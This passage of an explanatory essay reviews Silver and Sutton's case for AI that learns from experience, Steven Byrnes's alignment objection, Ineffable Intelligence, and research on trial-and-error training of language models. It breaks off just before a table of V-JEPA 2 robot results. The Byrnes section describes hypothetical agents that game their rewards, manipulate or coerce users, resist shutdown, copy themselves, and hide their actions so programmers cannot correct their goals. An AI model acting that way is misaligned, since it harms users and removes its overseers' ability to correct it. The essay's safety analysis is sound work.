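Silver and Sutton first claim, cautiously, that imitating human data has not by itself reached superhuman intelligence in many important fields and probably can't. Later in the essay, they make the stronger claim that agents trained in human terms cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. Their main premise is that new theorems and inventions are, by definition, not in the data. They also say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but offer no measurement of it.

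The stronger claim doesn't follow from the premise. A theorem that nobody has proved is missing from the data, but the data does contain the axioms and methods of proof, and a system may be able to combine them to prove it.

A learner can also do better than everyone it copies. Suppose a thousand doctors each recognise a certain disease 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A model that learns from all their records and gives the most common diagnosis for each kind of case will almost always be right. But if the doctors all learned the same false rule, the model will repeat it. So imitation is limited where people share a mistake or where nobody has yet made the necessary observation, as in Silver's flat-earth example.

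Silver and Sutton also say that an agent which learns from experts' opinions of its actions can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. That is true, but people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, such as a clever proof or a funny joke. The agent is therefore limited by what its raters can recognise, which may be well beyond what they can do. The limit is lowest where results are hard to foresee, as with a new drug or a business plan.

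All this is a good reason to add experience to human data, but not to replace it. Silver and Sutton call for learning that is "predominantly" from experience, and their best example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs.

### How clear are the signals?

As Silver and Sutton say, the world has plenty of numbers that could serve as rewards, but it is harder to know how much an agent could learn from each one.

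Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent could look for a stronger material by maximising the strength that a simulator reports. The result comes quickly and depends only on the agent's proposal, although it is only as good as the simulator. They also suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could use measurements of carbon dioxide. One part per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide weighs nearly 8 billion tonnes, so preventing a million tonnes of emissions would change the reading by about 0.0001 parts per million. No instrument could detect this, and everyone else's emissions would swamp it. The agent would need a more local signal, such as the output of a particular power station, and someone would have to choose it.

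Exam results fall between these extremes. From two Spanish exam scores a year, a tutor can learn little about which of several hundred lessons helped. Value functions are supposed to bridge the gap between actions and delayed results, as they did in games, but AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games, far more data than a tutor can get from one student.

Signals such as profit and "likes" are quick and exact, but they often measure something other than what people want. The signals closest to what people care about, such as health over a decade, tend to be slow and to have many causes. The essay gives good reasons to think that grounded rewards exist for a wide range of goals, but very little reason to think an agent could learn efficiently from most of them.

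### Added risks, claimed benefits

Silver and Sutton accept that such agents would bring new dangers, including job losses. They say that an agent pursuing long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, so it requires a high degree of trust. Its reasoning may also be harder to follow.

Silver and Sutton weigh these against three possible safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can notice that it is upsetting people and stop. Second, its reward can adapt. In a well-known thought experiment, a system with the goal of making paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources, and Silver and Sutton think signs of human concern could change the reward long before that. They add that perfect alignment, a match between what a system pursues and what people intend, is not guaranteed. Third, physical experience takes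 time, which may slow down any AI that is improving itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials in patients, however clever its designer.

### Byrnes's objection

Some days later Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, published a long reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agreed that powerful AI would probably look more like MuZero than like a language model, but strongly disagreed that a reward adjusted by the user would make it safe.

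One problem is that a reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned a high score by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Byrnes suggests that a capable fitness agent might attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to record more sleep, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam result might use the time to acquire money and then bribe the examiner.

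An agent may also come to want something other than its reward. It judges plans with a learned value function, which can be wrong about plans it has never tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they have learned not to want it. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's effects, which amounts to editing their own reward. A programmer would not want an agent to change its own reward this way. Experience usually corrects a mistaken value after the agent tries the plan, but that is too late if the agent has already rewritten its reward function or copied itself to another computer.

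Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while. He thinks it will fail suddenly when an agent plans well enough to see a correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goals might hide what it is doing to prevent them.

Byrnes then turns to the two-level reward, imagining a "good" button and a "bad" button that choose among reward functions with 100 adjustable numbers. If all of those functions would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, choosing among them more carefully doesn't help. If the user's feedback is itself the final goal, the agent can get more of it by manipulating or coercing the user. Silver had said of this problem on DeepMind's podcast, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes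 credited him with recognising the problem but saw nothing in his remarks that pointed towards a solution.

Byrnes uses examples, not a proof, to argue that every reward function would be dangerous, and he challenges readers to write down one that he can't find a way to game. The painkiller example shows the same pattern on a small scale, since fixing one fault in the fitness reward created another. But it doesn't show that such faults must become catastrophic. That depends on how capable the agent is and what it can affect. For example, an agent that can only send messages to a phone can't force anyone onto a treadmill.

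In June 2025 Byrnes argued in a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, that failures of this kind would return as a serious problem because programmers write rewards for such agents in code, not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's proposal partly addresses this, since their reward network takes in the user's conversation with the agent and could in principle include a language model that knows what people normally mean by fitness. A strong agent would still have an incentive to find cases that the language model misjudges.

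### What human data gives for free

Byrnes argues that the human data Silver and Sutton want to leave behind would not by itself teach an AI how to behave. An observer without social instincts who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but not whether to queue politely or push in. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, and Byrnes thinks this comes from innate drives.

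A pretrained language model gets something similar from learning to produce whatever people would write, so it reproduces much of their kindness and respect for rules along with their knowledge. Byrnes therefore took the friendliness of the language models of 2025 as modest evidence that they were safe. Friendliness in an agent that had learned only from reward would not reassure him. He expects such an agent to cooperate only when it benefits from doing so, unless its designers find a reward that makes it care about people. He thinks such a reward probably exists and has been trying to work out how the human brain produces that care, but says nobody has a plan yet.

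One commenter on the post wondered whether developers would have to stop agents from gaming their rewards anyway, because an agent that cheats on its training tasks never becomes very capable. That would be good for safety. Byrnes agreed that developers could teach a system not to cheat in obvious ways, just as they teach it to get the right answer in mathematics. Another commenter expected such fixes to work in every tested case and then fail in an extreme one. A third pointed out that reinforcement learning might produce a loose collection of habits instead of a schemer, and compared this to a mathematician who would probably refuse a drug that gave only the feeling of having solved a famous problem. Byrnes replied that his argument held whether the agent was thinking about its reward or had simply come to see ruthless behaviour as right.

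Byrnes is nearly certain that such an agent would be faking its kindness, which is hard to accept without an experiment on agents of this kind, and he had none. But a weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on the essay's safety claims. An agent that notices people's distress can use the information to stop causing it or to conceal the cause, and Silver and Sutton don't explain what would make it choose the first. Byrnes is also right that their second benefit, a reward that people can correct, depends on people remaining able to correct it.

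### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's new company follows the approach set out in the essay. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* (2026) notes that Silver was also central to building Gemini, Google's family of language models, so he knows the rival approach well. He told WIRED that he left DeepMind because he wanted a laboratory devoted "a hundred percent" to learning from experience, and promised to give whatever he earns from his shares to charity.

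Ineffable Intelligence was registered as a company in London in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. The British government also invested through its Sovereign AI Fund, but DSIT's announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, did not give the amount.

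The money is for a "superlearner", a system that would discover everything for itself, from how to move to new science. Sequoia Capital describes an agent that learns endlessly "in a world built to teach it", and hopes it will reinvent language, mathematics and technology before going beyond them. Ineffable Intelligence plans to do much of this in simulation. Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* advertises a technical job at the company, and Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* says the system will generate knowledge by interacting with "engineering environments".

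Training of this kind needs computers that can run a fast loop of acting, observing, scoring and updating, whereas pretraining has all its data from the start. The chipmaker NVIDIA said in May 2026 that its engineers were working with Ineffable's on hardware and software for this loop, and that the learner might need new kinds of network because its experience would be so unlike text. In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable still had no product.

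In September Ineffable added six people it calls cofounders. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, and three of those had helped him build AlphaStar, the program that beat top players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. By early December, news about the company had covered money, hardware and staff, but no technical results.

For now, the case for the company rests on Silver's record with games. Sequoia Capital points out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reached a rating above 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for AlphaGo. On the rating scale that chess and Go players use, a gap of 1,300 points means that the weaker side can expect to win about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search, so learning without human games can't account for the whole gap. Go also has complete rules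 and a clear winner, and anyone who builds a simulated universe has to supply both.

The plan fits poorly with the essay. Silver and Sutton had criticised earlier agents for failing to get from simulation to reality, and had proposed closing that gap with real signals such as heart rates and exam results. A learner in a simulated world can discover anything that follows from the simulator's rules, which is ideal for mathematics, but experiments there can't reveal physics that its designers left out. Simulation also removes most of the third safety benefit, because simulated years can pass in days. Sutton's own company, Oak Lab, rejects synthetic data.

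The two-level reward would also be difficult to use. It starts with a user saying what she wants, and a learner trained without human data would not understand her. Ineffable would have to teach the learner a human language at some point or put people into its simulated world, and either would bring human data back in.

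## Trial-and-error training of language models, 2024 to 2026

By the time Ineffable Intelligence set out to build a learner without human data, the large laboratories had settled on pretraining a network on human text and then training it by trial and error on tasks whose results can be checked. OpenAI's earlier Universe agents failed because they pressed keys at random and almost never earned a reward. Pretraining removes this obstacle because a pretrained model solves some problems on its first try, which gives trial and error successes to reinforce.

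### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Its environment is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model writing in ordinary English can produce plausible but incorrect proofs, which Lean would reject.

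Few people write proofs in Lean. The hundred thousand from which AlphaProof started had taken mathematicians many years, according to Silver and Sutton. For more practice material, DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The translations supplied questions without answers, and AlphaProof had to find the answers by practising:

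1. It takes a statement and searches through possible proof steps, trying to prove or disprove it.
2. Lean checks the result.
3. Training uses each proof that passes to strengthen the language model.
4. The improved model goes on to harder problems.

Even a mistranslated problem can be useful practice, because it is still a precise statement that may have a proof or a disproof. AlphaProof went on to generate a hundred million proofs, about a thousand for each one that people had written.

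In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

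AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, proved some of them, and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original. But it practiced only in Lean, as AlphaZero practiced only on board games, so its success provides little evidence about whether practice can widen a system's abilities.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, used a similar loop on ordinary text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, begin by describing R1-Zero, a model trained by trial and error directly after pretraining, without anyone writing worked examples for it to copy.

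1. The program picked 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The instructions asked only for some reasoning, then a final answer, in a fixed format.
2. Another program marked the answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known one, or ran a piece of code against a set of tests. An answer also earned reward for following the format.
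3. Training made the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The third step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's reward, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one answer is right, its A is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

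If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time, just as POET kept only obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for its walkers.

Two limits keep the changes small. Training gives no further credit for an answer once its probability has moved by more than a set factor, and it adds a small penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model.

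R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, producing about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues see this as a strategy the model developed for itself. But people also write "wait" when they notice a mistake, so training may have strengthened a habit picked up from human text.

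R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for general use, Guo and colleagues added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more trial and error, and a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's scores, which modestly supports Silver and Sutton's view that human language isn't the best medium for thinking.

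The method also depends heavily on the marking program. No program can tell good answers to general requests from bad ones, so Guo and colleagues trained another neural network to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Models learn to exploit such a network if they train against it for long enough, so DeepSeek used it only for the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage. A program could mark software engineering work, but the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little of this training, and R1 improved little on real software tasks.

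### More reliable, or more capable?

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, to do reliably what it could already do occasionally, or both. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have a lot of potential for reasoning, which is consistent with either explanation.

Researchers can tell the two apart by letting a model try each problem many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any one try. In 32 tries, it has an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of solving each at least once. If training raises its chance on one problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, its average score on a single try rises from 5% to 30%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 tries falls from 81% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

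Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked this question about real models in *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* They found that the advantage of trained models over their base models shrank as both got more tries. On this view, practice makes a model more reliable but doesn't teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took an open 7-billion-parameter model that had never had trial-and-error training, and trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. At first it could not solve any of the puzzles, so a reward alone would have taught it nothing. They therefore had it imitate a DeepSeek reasoning model's correct solutions before training it by trial and error. Then they gave it 32 tries at each of 100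 very hard Olympiad-style problems and at each problem in the 2025 AIME. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 32 tries | AIME, one try | AIME, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 2.8 | 29 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Imitation, then trial and error with a bonus for unusual solutions | 3.2 | 36 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

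Practice on puzzles raised the number of hard problems the model could solve over repeated tries from 23 to 29 or 36, but hardly changed its score on a single try. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues described. On the AIME, however, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. The imitated model belongs to a family trained through practice on mathematics, so the puzzle-trained model may have gained some mathematical skill indirectly by copying that model's way of reasoning.

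To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues built a classifier that sorts each passage of reasoning into one of nine types, such as calculating, checking, guessing and backtracking. Imitation taught the model to guess and backtrack, which it had almost never done on the hard problems. Ordinary trial and error then gave it longer runs of calculating and checking, but cut its guessing by 70% and its backtracking by 80%. The model had become good at choosing the right approach the first time on the practice puzzles, so guessing and backtracking were mostly wasted effort there, but on hard mathematics the first approach is often wrong.

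The bonus was meant to prevent this loss by giving extra reward to correct solutions with steps that the model would have been unlikely to produce before trial-and-error training. Wrong answers got no bonus, however unusual they were. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and guessing recovered to about 60% of its earlier level.

The bonus helped, but the explanation for its success is less certain. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version could not, but only 24 of its 512 tries at them succeeded, an average of one and a half per problem. Only three of the successful tries contained the recovery patterns that the bonus was meant to preserve. Maniparambil and colleagues also reported the version of the model from when its mathematics scores peaked during training, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

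### From games to reasoning problems

Practising on many different games might teach more general skills than practising on four puzzles. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built *GlyphBench*, a set of more than 360 game tasks for language models. Each task shows the state of the game as a grid of text characters with a legend. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 of these tasks at once, for about 100,000 games in total. It then solved 63.48% of held-out problems in Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems, which was more than the untrained model or versions trained on mathematics or on code.

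Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite similar earlier results. In the ViGaL experiments, practice on arcade games improved a model's answers to mathematics questions that include pictures. Other researchers found that practice on Tetris or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved performance in other games, planning problems and a simulated online shop.

Together these studies are good evidence that practice can transfer between different kinds of task, but weak evidence that games are better practice than mathematics. That comparison depends on how well the researchers designed the mathematics training and which test they chose. Reasoning Gym's problems, like games, have results that a program can check, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice transfers to work that a program can't check.

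DeepSeek's results give some idea of what happens to that kind of work. Guo and colleagues tested the model just before and just after the stage in which it practised mainly on reasoning problems.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| Following instructions exactly | 71.7 | 72.0 |
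| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

DeepSeek's model got much better at mathematics and somewhat better at programming and science. On two tests of open-ended requests, one score rose and the other fell. In the final stage, DeepSeek rewarded the model directly for answers that people would prefer, and both scores rose sharply, to 87.6 and 92.3. This added training broadened the model's abilities much more than transfer from reasoning practice did.

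### Would many more environments help?

If practice on a few kinds of task helps only with similar tasks, developers could train models on many more kinds. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made this argument for Universe in 2016, and the CoinRun experiments later gave it some support. Language models make the idea more practical, because almost any program that reads and writes text can serve as an environment.

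R1 couldn't use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues thought it would not be hard to build environments that teach a model to use them. They also expected machines to overtake people at any task that a program can grade reliably, however hard people find it.

In the weaker version of the argument, each new environment adds its own skill, so the model becomes broader only as fast as people can build environments. In the stronger version, a model that has practised in enough environments starts to do well in ones it has never seen. The evidence from *GlyphBench* and the puzzle experiment favours the stronger version when the new environments are similar to the ones the model trained in. No one knows how many environments it would take for skills to carry over to very different tasks, such as from computer games to legal work. Even in CoinRun, a very simple game, agents needed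 thousands of levels before their skill carried over to new levels.

Combining many environments also takes careful engineering. Creus Castanyer and colleagues limited the total reward in every standard task to between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to train on several at once, and ended each game after at most 512 turns to control costs. Training remained sensitive to its settings. In the easiest version of Snake, one learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, produced an average score of 0.9 out of a possible 1, but doubling it made training collapse and scores fall towards zero.

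The marking program is the hardest part to supply. People can write thousands of environments for programming, mathematics and games, where success is easy to define, but it is much harder to write one that rewards a good essay or sound legal advice. Even a very large collection would therefore probably favor tasks where success is easy to define, and its builders would still rely on transfer for the tasks it left out.

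### What the models of 2026 can and can't do

The best evidence for this approach comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, an internal Claude model had found, without human input, the core of a new algorithm for a basic problem in logic, as Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The algorithm overturned a widely held assumption about how long the problem takes to solve.

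These results refute the claim that a system which starts from human data can't go beyond what people know. They don't show how much trial and error contributed, because the models had also learned from a huge amount of human mathematics and could use a great deal of computation on each problem. Practice on short problems with known answers probably helped, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much.

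Results on ordinary office work were less impressive. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to how well a model would do this work. Measured against Epoch's standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

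On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Relying on first attempts resembles the loss of backtracking that Maniparambil and colleagues saw, but their model was far smaller, and the resemblance may be a coincidence. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias matters for training because one way to extend practice to tasks that no program can check is to have a model grade the work.

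In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Practice that transfers well between checkable tasks but poorly beyond them would produce such a gap. The gap could also have other causes, since open-ended tasks tend to be longer and to depend on knowledge that an organisation has never written down.

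Epoch also set a high standard by asking the models to match professionals in their own jobs. A model that gets at least 65% of the way to that standard on work it never practised is far broader than AlphaZero or AdA. Most of that breadth probably came from human text, which covers far more kinds of work than any collection of checkable tasks.

### Learning after release: notes in context

A new employee usually improves by learning how the organisation works. The weights of most language models stay fixed after release, so new experience has to be kept in the model's input text or in a separate library of lessons, unless developers update the weights.

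The simplest method is to leave a record of earlier attempts in the model's context, the text it can see while it works. Gou, Tu and colleagues tested this on 749 software-engineering tasks in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026). Their model solved 5.3% of the tasks on a single try without any record, and 76.4% when it had the record of its earlier work on the same task. In six text-adventure games, its average score rose from 18.5 to 45.6 out of 100.

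This is very fast learning, but the test was made easier by the model largely repeating something it had already worked out, since the researchers kept the record of a successful run for each software task. The records were also long, typically more than 80,000 tokens per task, and the improvement disappears without them.

Shorter notes take up less space, but the model has to be able to use them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared two versions of a harness in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival across nine floors. One gave the model the full history of the game, and the other gave it a compact memory of plans, landmarks and recent actions, plus guidance for the current floor. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol levelled off at about 11% of the maximum reward, even with more reasoning. With the compact memory, it reached 15.8% at the highest reasoning setting. Luna, another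 model from the same family, did better with the full history. Each average comes from five games, so small differences may be due to luck.

### Learning after release: a library of lessons

A library stores lessons outside the model, which looks up the relevant ones when it needs them. The library in *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) had one section for strategies that had worked and another for warnings. After each round of practice, a language model read the best and worst attempts and wrote short lessons from them. The agent looked up two strategies and one warning at every step, instead of once at the start of the task. An agent shopping online, for example, needs different advice when it is choosing a category than when it is comparing two products twenty steps later.

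Each lesson's score was the reward of the attempt it came from. When a section was full, a new lesson could enter only if it scored higher than the lowest-scoring lesson in it. But if rewards can only be 0 or 1, every strategy from a successful attempt scores 1, so a full section would never accept another strategy, however good.

In *Complementary RL*, Muhtar, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a room in a simplified dungeon game. A library of lessons written in advance helped at first, but its benefit faded as the agents improved, because the lessons suited weaker players. Updating the library during training helped only slightly if the model that wrote the lessons stayed the same. Training that model too, by rewarding it when its lessons led to success, worked better.

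Agents can also come to depend on the library. When Muhtar and colleagues supplied lessons in every practice game, their agents stopped improving too early, so they had them play half their games without lessons. The agents also played many copies of the same task at once and filled the library with near-duplicates, which made useful lessons harder to find. A model therefore regularly merged some entries and deleted others.

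Both groups built their libraries while the agent's weights were still changing. A released agent with fixed weights would outgrow its lessons more slowly, but it would still collect duplicates and could still rely on bad advice.

### Learning after release: changed weights

A model with experience stored in its weights no longer needs to keep notes. The obvious way to store it there is to train the model on records of its own attempts. When Gou and colleagues did this, their model solved only 8.0% of the software tasks, compared with 5.3% with no experience. The records contain many aimless and repeated steps, which the model learns to imitate.

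Their alternative, which they call experience distillation, takes three steps:

1. The model attempts a task several times, and the researchers keep the record.
2. They return to each point in the record and ask the model what it would do there now, with a summary of the whole experience in front of it.
3. They train a copy of the model, which can't see the summary, to make the same choices.

The copy solved 51.4% of the software tasks without notes. The notes had raised the success rate from 5.3% to 76.4%, so the copy kept about 65% of the improvement. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 17.7% and needed at least nine times as many attempts. In the text adventures, the copy kept 93% of the improvement.

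The method mostly stored solutions to the tasks the model had practised. The model's success rate rose by 46 percentage points on those tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 software tasks it had not practised.

Gou and colleagues also repeated the cycle five times on the six games, discarding the old records each time, and the average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. Because the games were the same in every cycle, the experiment didn't test whether new learning caused the loss of old skills. Five cycles were also probably too few to reveal the gradual loss of the ability to learn that continual backpropagation was designed to prevent.

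In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and then try again with that advice. If the second attempt succeeded, they trained the model to produce it without the advice. In Sokoban, where the model had to work out the rules for itself, one model scored 0.87 out of 1 after this training, compared with 0.06 after ordinary trial and error with the same amount of practice. Another model improved only from 0.04 to 0.20, and the gains on a question-answering task were small. Like the orders that Turing wanted to give his child machine, written advice tells the model much more than a reward of 0 or 1. But the advice has to be right, and Muhtar and colleagues warn that weak models often invent explanations for their failures.

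All these experiments took place in laboratories, but *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changed the weights of a model that suggests code as developers at Tencent Cloud type. Dong and colleagues recorded the text before and after each gap in the code, waited until the programmer had moved on, and took whatever code was then in the gap as the right answer. A second language model cut this down to the piece the programmer had needed at that moment, and further checks removed faulty code and passwords. They trained the model on 50,000 of these examples.

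Over five months, as the team improved this process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. It rose from 25.0% to 37.6% among customers outside the company, whose code was not used in training, so the model had learned more than the habits of one group of programmers.

Dong and colleagues present this as learning from experience, but the model learns to copy the final code, which people wrote. The experience lies in how the researchers found the examples. A programmer's correction shows where the model went wrong in real work, which code from the internet can't do.

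Some of the problems Dong and colleagues had came from their mixture of training examples. Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, but when they included too many such cases, it became too reluctant to help. They expect a harder problem as the model improves. The code a programmer leaves in place may be a temporary workaround, and a model that treats every correction as the right answer will learn to write workarounds.

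## Learning from the physical world, 2022 to 2026

The programming model at Tencent learned from real corrections, but only to text. Some researchers think a system also needs experience of physical things to become general. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings through a body as a foundation for AGI. Brooks and the developmental roboticists had held similar views, but their learning methods were far weaker.

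### What handling things teaches

Part of the argument is that a robot can learn causes by acting. A camera pointed at a shop door records that the door opens when people approach. It may not show whether they push the door or a sensor opens it, but a robot that walks up without pushing will find out. Handling objects also teaches that they persist, since a cup hidden behind a cereal box is still there when the box moves. It also teaches how the result depends on the force used. A paper cup slips from a loose grip and collapses in a tight one, and few people have written down the force needed to hold it.

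Jiang, Chen and colleagues draw support from cognitive science. In 2005 Linda Smith proposed that thinking develops from physical interaction, as when infants learn how objects behave by touching them. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier had argued in 1999 that an animal's body helps determine how it moves, through its shape, weight and friction. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also claim support from Turing, although in 1950 he was undecided about whether a machine should start with sense organs or with chess.

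One objection is that a learner can get much of this second-hand. A video of someone crushing a paper cup shows what a tight grip does, and a good simulator can calculate it. So the practical disagreement is about how much a system has to learn about the physical world with its own body, and experiments since 2022 offer some evidence.

### LeCun's plan

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees that language is the wrong place to start. But in a plan he published in 2022, he expected machines to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. The plan centres on a world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

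A video generator has to predict every pixel, so to continue a film of a windy field it must guess where each blade of grass will go. A JEPA first converts the picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts only the representation of what comes next. Nobody can predict how each blade will move, so training encourages the model to leave that detail out and keep things it can predict, such as the path of a ball.

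LeCun wanted several of these predictors, each predicting over a different length of time, so that a machine could plan both a journey and the next step. According to *VJEPA* (2026), his plan avoided reconstructing the scene or modelling reward, but did not specify a training method.

MuZero's hidden states can also leave things out, but they keep whatever helps it earn reward in one game, so its model is of little use for another goal. A JEPA learns without any reward, and a person can set the goal afterwards, for example by supplying a picture of the finished job, so one model can serve many goals. Its weakness is that it may leave out things that matter because they are hard to predict, such as a child who may run in front of a car.

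LeCun's approach is closer to the pretraining of language models than to trial and error, because the system first learns from recordings of events it took no part in and acts only later.

### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested this route at Meta, with LeCun among the researchers. They blanked out parts of video clips and trained a network to fill in the missing representations, reducing the error

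|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

Here x is the clip with parts missing and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, which turns video into representations, P is the predictor, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The copy is needed because a single encoder producing both sides could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation, without learning anything.

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene, using less than 62 hours of video of people controlling an arm remotely. They worked out each movement from the gripper's position in each frame, but gave the network no rewards and no information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

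To use the model, they gave a robot arm a picture of the goal, and it repeated these steps:

1. The encoder turns the camera's current view and the goal picture into representations.
2. The program samples 800 possible movements, and the model predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. The program finds the predictions closest to the goal, samples new movements similar to those, and refines its choice over ten rounds.
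4. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the process starts again from a new view.

Distance from the goal is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers. If the goal were (0.8, 0.5), a movement predicted to lead to (0.2, 0.9) would end 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 away, and one predicted to lead to (0.7, 0.6) would end 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 away.

Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy robot movements from over a million recordings, and trained Octo further on the collection that supplied the 62 hours. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

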